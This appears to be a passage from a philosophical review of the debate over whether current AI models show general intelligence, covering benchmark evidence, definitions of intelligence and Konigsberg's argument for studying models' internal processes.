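In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply published in *Nature* and in a longer version, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus deny that current models have the flexibility and reliability that general intelligence requires. They say that developers train models for benchmarks, and that performance drops when conditions change slightly. They cite a study of medical questions in which models stayed accurate when key information was missing but became unstable after small changes.

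More testing could settle this disagreement, and some of the evidence has already changed. Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote that models struggle with long tasks, but even METR's lowest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was about 11 hours. METR didn't consider that estimate robust. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results also weaken the claim that models succeed only on familiar problems. Neither result shows how reliable models are at ordinary work, and the games and software tasks cover only a small part of what people do.

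Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite economic evidence, including an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. This is weak evidence about intelligence. Businesses can be slow to use a capable system, and Chen and his co-authors deny that profitability is part of general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues say their score doesn't directly predict automation.

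Another factual question is how well we understand the models. In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that only the human mind is a black box. Engineers built language models and know the principle on which the models work, the statistical optimisation of token prediction. Vannacci considers this enough to explain the models' behaviour without supposing that they are intelligent. Bergen, however, told Johnson that we lack a detailed account of how models' abilities emerged.

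They may both be right, because they are describing different levels. We can't infer from a network's training rule which algorithm the trained network uses. Researchers know that models were trained to predict tokens, for example, but still disagree about how the models add two numbers. Vannacci would accept that a system is intelligent only if its known mechanism couldn't fully account for its behaviour. But a program and its weights account for everything a computer does, so no computer could meet this standard, and people wouldn't meet it either if neuroscientists completely explained the brain.

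### Disagreements about the definition

Other replies to the comment would stand even if everyone agreed on what the models can do. Readers posted several of these under *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers. Daniel Story pointed out that the comment defines general intelligence by what humans can do, but dismisses the demand for a body as a bias towards humans. If controlling a body is one of the cognitive tasks that people do, a system without a body fails at a task the definition includes. Will Conner suggested that general intelligence may require forming new goals in unfamiliar situations. The comment had already argued that an oracle could be intelligent even if it spoke only when asked.

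They also answered the objection that children learn from far fewer examples than language models. They wrote that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good a player as one who took a single year. This is true of skill at chess, but Chollet would say that the faster learner is more intelligent. No experiment could settle this disagreement, because both sides accept the same facts about the players and use "intelligence" for different things.

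The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised Block's objection, that a lookup table could do the same tasks without being intelligent. He also explained why it is fair to treat people and machines differently. A quick look is enough to identify fruit in a grocery shop, but it wouldn't be if we knew that many people had been working hard to make things that merely look like fruit. Similarly, we know that other people have brains like ours, so their behaviour is better evidence of intelligence than the same behaviour in a machine designed to produce it.

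Maudlin is right about the evidence, but when another commenter asked whether any performance could be good enough, he said no. He added that language models prove that an unintelligent system with mostly good outputs needn't be larger than the universe. That follows only if we already know that language models are unintelligent. The lookup table was a good example because we could see that it doesn't work anything out. We can't see that in a language model, which is far too small to store a separate answer for every prompt.

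In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) raises a similar worry about systems built to seem intelligent, calling it circular to use the same tests to build a system and to judge it. He prefers to say that a model behaves "as if" it knows the law, rather than that it knows it. He accepts that the distinction hardly matters for code, since a program either runs or doesn't. He calls his target functionalism, but describes it as the view that anything that consistently behaves as if it were intelligent is intelligent. Most functionalists also care about internal states, so they needn't accept the comment's argument.

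Quattrociocchi and colleagues reject definitions based on behaviour too, and say the comment weakens the original meaning of AGI. But one definition they appeal to, Legg and Hutter's, is based only on behaviour. Their best example of a difference in process also shows up in outputs, if confidence is recorded as well as the verdict. In a study of how people and language models rate news sources, the two often reached the same verdict, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement while models answered confidently.

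*Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher's blog post, criticises the question more than the argument, because the comment moves from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if they were the same thing. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) objects to treating cognitive abilities as all or nothing, because people have them to different degrees. If general intelligence is also a matter of degree, two researchers could agree on every score a system gets and still disagree about whether those scores are high enough to count as general intelligence.

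### Konigsberg's case for evidence about process

Konigsberg (2026), in *Beyond Behavior*, argues that better benchmarks can't settle the question, because different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. A system may reach an answer by breaking the problem into parts, remembering a similar one, or picking up on the wording of the question. A benchmark records the answer but not which mechanism produced it. A score of 90 per cent therefore supports the claim that a system gets 90 per cent of the answers right, but not the claim that it reasons.

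He compares AI research to psychology before the late 1950s, when behaviourists accepted only observable behaviour as evidence. Psychologists later found rigorous ways to study mental processes. In 1971, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings and asked whether they depicted the same object from different angles. Each additional 60 degrees between the two views added about a second to the response time, as if people were turning one of the objects in their minds. Recording only whether the answers were right would have missed this pattern.

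But response time is also behaviour. The psychologists learned about structure by observing more behaviour, just as we could tell bubble sort from merge sort by timing them. Several kinds of evidence that Konigsberg recommends are also behavioural. He cites experiments from 2023 in which adding an irrelevant sentence to school mathematics problems lowered some models' accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. The researchers only asked the models different questions, though he says they had to go beyond the behavioural framework to discover this. He also suggests comparing problems with a familiar structure and new content to problems with a new structure and familiar content. A system that reasons should find the first kind easier, and one that has memorised should find the second easier.

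Konigsberg's argument that behaviour can never be enough is strongest for systems that would respond identically to every input. If systems would respond differently to some inputs, the difficulty is practical, because nobody can test every input. Examining the systems' internals can then help researchers choose which inputs to test. Konigsberg wants researchers to study internals by tracing a model's circuits, disabling its components and following how its abilities develop during training. He accepts that these methods are immature and should supplement behavioural tests rather than replace them.

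*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence for cognitive abilities in models and finds that most of it is behavioural. Few experiments establish whether a model uses the information inside it. The strongest evidence from inside language models concerns world models, but only in limited domains such as board games.

Even with more of these experiments, we couldn't reach a verdict on Astra without knowing which kinds of internal organisation count. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) proposes a list of structural requirements and argues that rising benchmark scores don't show that any system meets them. Konigsberg offers no such list and says it is still an open question whether anything that happens in a neural network deserves to be called reasoning. Block also struggled to say what the table lacked. Evidence from inside the models wouldn't necessarily favour the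 sceptics, since *Understanding Large Language Models* reports striking similarities between the models' internal processing and human cognition.

Some engineers would reply that they need to know only whether a system works. Konigsberg agrees, as long as the system is used under the conditions in which they tested it. But a hospital will see patients with combinations of symptoms that no test included. A diagnostic tool that works out what the symptoms mean together might handle such a patient, while one that matches each case to earlier ones could miss the diagnosis.
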